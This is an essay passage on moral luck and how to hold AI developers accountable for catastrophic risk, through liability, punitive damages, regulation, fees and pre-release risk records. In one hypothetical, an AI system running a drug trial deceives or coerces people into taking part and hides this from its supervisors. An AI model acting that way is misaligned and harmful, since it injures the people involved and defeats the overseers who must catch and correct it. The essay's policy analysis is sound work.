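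The same mistake can favour going ahead. A builder who agrees with Williams might think that success would justify her, and treat this as a further reason to take the chance. But she has already counted the benefits of success. Hoping they will vindicate her doesn't make them larger or more likely, and it gives her an excuse to put off justifying the risk.

Belief in moral luck could still affect how people behave. It might make a careless builder more careful, because she would imagine herself responsible for actual deaths and not just for a risk of them. It might also make an optimist more reckless, because she would expect to deserve less blame if all went well. Nobody can tell from the philosophy alone which effect would be stronger.

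Belief in moral luck would matter most to someone who wanted to avoid being to blame for a catastrophe. Suppose her system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and if she refuses to build it, a rival will certainly build one with an 11% chance. If she refuses, any catastrophe will be the rival's doing. But with eight billion people alive, the extra percentage point adds 80 million expected deaths, far too many to accept for the sake of a better moral record. A better reason to refuse may be that the people at risk never agreed to let her gamble with their lives. That reason is just as strong whether or not moral luck exists.

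## Holding AI builders to account before the outcome is known

People whose lives are put at risk without their consent need some way to hold the risk-takers to account. The usual way is to make whoever causes harm pay for it. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro, explains why this works fairly well for drivers, who have a reason to slow down if they must pay for any injuries. It works much less well when the harm could be larger than anyone can pay for.

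Suppose the second company is worth $500 billion and its system kills a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths alone come to about $10 trillion, and bankrupting the company would recover at most 5% of that. Insurance wouldn't add much, because current policies, as Weil understands them, stop at around $10 billion, enough to cover about a thousand deaths. If the system kills everyone, there will be no claimant, court or company left.

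Success, meanwhile, brings wealth and credit. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to eight billion people is $80 billion, so the world should refuse the bet. But a company that can lose at most $500 billion would count its expected loss as $500,000. Its leaders would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a far weaker one than if they counted everyone's lives.

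### When rules beat lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when safety rules do better than lawsuits. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best amount of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A company that expects to pay only if someone sues, and can't pay more than it owns, instead minimises

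*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit and *y* is the company's assets. If *h* is $10 trillion, *y* is $500 billion and *q* is 50%, the company will take only as much care as would make sense for a $250 billion accident. If nobody would survive to sue, *q* is zero and liability provides no reason for care at all.

Regulators, by contrast, can't tell how dangerous each company is, so in the model they set one standard, suited to the average. Safer companies then take more care than they need to, and more dangerous ones take too little. Shavell shows that regulation still works better than liability if companies have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or are similar enough in how dangerous they are. In less extreme cases it is best to use both, setting a lower standard for everyone and relying on the threat of lawsuits to push the more dangerous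 companies beyond it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison.

An AI catastrophe could exceed any company's assets and leave nobody to sue, so both factors favour regulation. The difference in knowledge between companies and officials favours liability instead. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that companies understand their systems better than officials do, and that no rules short of a ban above some level of capability can make arbitrarily capable systems safe. An article in Lawfare warns that rules may also go out of date quickly, for example if they cover only models above a certain size and smaller ones become dangerous.

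These are good objections to detailed rules, but they don't make liability after a catastrophe more effective. A company may know its own risk better than any official does and still have too little reason to act on it. Shavell also finds that liability is even weaker when companies underestimate the risk.

### Lewis's lottery

A court might still be able to punish the second company's leaders after a catastrophe. Anyone who denies moral luck then needs a reason to punish them more than the first company's leaders. Lewis offers a reason in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* that treats both groups as equally to blame.

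In Lewis's example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. Dee kills his enemy and is put to death, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis thinks they are equally wicked and dangerous. He imagines a court that sentences everyone convicted of attempted murder to draw a straw, with death for a short one. Someone who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones.

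Lewis then changes the procedure one step at a time. An official could draw the straws before the trial. Winners could get a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime and see whether a stand-in for the victim dies. Finally, the court could treat the original crime as its own re-enactment, so that the criminal dies if his victim did. Lewis sees no significant difference in justice between one step and the next, and the last step is what courts already do. Dee and Dum therefore received the same sentence, a risk of death equal to the one they imposed.

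Lewis isn't sure this lottery is fair. One man dies and the other goes free, which hardly looks like equal treatment. But we already accept lotteries as fair when a burden is hard to divide, and criminals know they will face this one when they choose to commit their crimes. Lewis thinks the defender of the lottery is winning the argument, yet he suspects the practice is unjust and admits he can't explain why.

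On this view, both AI companies entered a lottery with a 5% chance of ruin, and the second lost. If penal lotteries are just, that could justify punishing the second company more harshly without appealing to moral luck. It wouldn't justify blaming it more, because losing a lottery doesn't make anyone guiltier. But Lewis's court convicts the winners too. If the law never condemns the first company for the risk it took, most people will conclude that the company did nothing wrong.

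Lewis's defence also works better for executions than for fines, because a court can divide a fine between offenders. Instead of leaving each company with a 5% chance of losing $500 billion, it could fine each of them $25 billion. It could also charge each company beforehand for the harm it risks. The expected harm from a 5% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is $500 billion, so this could cost a company twenty times as much, on average, as bankrupting it afterward. Lamond mentions other grounds for giving equally blameworthy people unequal sentences, such as hiding evidence or showing remorse, but those depend on what the offenders do rather than on luck.

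### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, for catastrophic risks that a smaller accident reveals. In his main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation would total $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

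He would also hold companies liable without proof of carelessness, and require them to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities grow. He was still making this case in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share:

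*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the system could be expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of injury is connected with the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1, and if they would reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average for all the compensable injuries. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI under such a rule over the July break-in, the jury would have had to consider what larger disaster OpenAI had risked, as well as what the break-in cost.

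Luck still affects who pays. If two companies run the same 0.2% risk and only one has a small accident, that one pays $2 billion and the other pays nothing. This is Lewis's lottery again, except that the courts survive the loser's accident and can impose the penalty. The size of the penalty also depends on how likely the small accident was. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, a $2 billion penalty would cost the company $200 million on average. Because *C*ₜ is an expected figure, the formula corrects for this by raising the total to $20 billion, but that is twice what Weil thinks insurers will now cover. The rarer the small accidents are, the larger the penalties must be, which brings back the problem of uninsurable liability that the scheme was meant to solve.

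Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to give such warnings. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large ones, so he wants the formula to give great weight to the connection between them. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil adds that developers might move abroad, and that courts couldn't reasonably hold a company liable for publishing research that made its rivals hurry. If builders are reckless partly because they speed up a race, liability won't cover that part of their recklessness.

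The scheme also faces legal obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they resist awards many times larger than the compensation. The ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1. Weil thinks legislation could remove some of these obstacles. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the scheme would work even then, because juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary wildly and companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

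Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of it, and that juries only need to be roughly right on average. But hindsight bias would push their estimates upward, so the errors wouldn't average out. Weil wants jurors to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the company deployed the system, without raising the figure because of the accident. Fischhoff's students couldn't do that when he asked them to. If the accident led jurors to put the risk at 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would double to $4 billion.

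Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for every large training run, before anything goes wrong. The fee would depend on the risk that surveyed experts assigned to the run. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward experts whose answers turned out to be more common than the other respondents had predicted. Both companies in the example would owe the same fee whatever happened next, which is what opponents of moral luck should want. But honest answers about an unprecedented catastrophe may still be wrong, and the government couldn't compensate anyone after an extinction either. Paying a fee also isn't the same as getting permission from the people at risk.

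### Judging how builders decide

Fees and damages both require a probability that experts can't agree on, but people can judge how a company reached its decision without one. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves to others. Accountability often only made people say what their audience wanted to hear or defend what they had already done. People thought more self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. That audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people decided than with the result.

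Judging people by their results sometimes works better than judging them by their methods. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. People held accountable for both had some of each advantage.

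A likely explanation is that people judged by their results find out when an approved method doesn't work, while people judged only on their method can follow it faithfully and never find out. But the forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right, and AI builders can't learn from catastrophes that way. They can learn from smaller predictions, such as how well a new model will hack or how long its safeguards will hold against testers. It makes sense to judge them by their results on these predictions, and by their reasoning on the chance of mass death.

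### Rules that apply before any harm

Some governments already judge developers this way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can tell it to restrict or withdraw a model. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act also address developers' conduct before a catastrophe. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

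Under rules like these, both companies in the example would have the same duties, and either could face a penalty for neglecting them even if its system worked perfectly. But a duty to publish a plan doesn't limit how much risk a company may take. A company could disclose everything, report every incident on time, and still release a system with a 5% chance of causing mass death.

AI companies have also pledged to admit the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, who are outsiders with employee-like access. These evaluators could closely resemble the audience that Lerner and Tetlock describe, especially if they arrive before the company commits to a release date. They will have less effect if the company can choose them, limit what they publish, or proceed despite their objections. A pledge is also easier to abandon than a law, particularly when a rival is catching up.

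### Writing it down before the release

Whoever judges the builders later will need to know what they believed at the time. Before each release, a company could record every senior researcher's estimate of the risk and the reasons for it, along with the safer options the company rejected and the evidence that would have made it stop. Dissenters could write their own statements, so that managers couldn't weaken or omit their objections when summarising them. An outside body could hold dated copies that nobody can edit.

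If a catastrophe followed, and judges began to feel that anyone could have seen it coming, they could check the record to see whether anyone had predicted it. The record would also make it harder for the company to claim that nobody had warned it. If the release proved harmless, the record could still show that the company had ignored its best researchers and been lucky.

Records won't remove outcome bias, which affects people even when they know the odds. An inquiry could reduce it by giving some reviewers the files from several releases with the results left out. This could work well for smaller failures and near misses, but it would be impossible for a famous disaster unless the reviewers had read the file before the release.

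Companies also have a motive to keep bad records. Under Weil's scheme, a memo that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% could cost the company billions, so lawyers might tell researchers to write nothing down. Courts and regulators could respond by assuming the worst about any company that has no records. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who deploy AI agents must answer for what the agents do even if they weren't at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. If builders have a similar duty, they owe an explanation whether or not they deserve blame, and saying that they kept no notes would be a poor explanation.

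Regulators could also compare the estimates with what happens. Suppose a company's researchers give 5% odds to each of a hundred minor failures, and twenty of them occur. If the failures were mostly unrelated, that is strong evidence that the researchers are overconfident, and a reason to distrust their 5% estimate for a catastrophe. But the file, including this comparison, protects people from extinction only if someone with the power to stop a release reads it beforehand.
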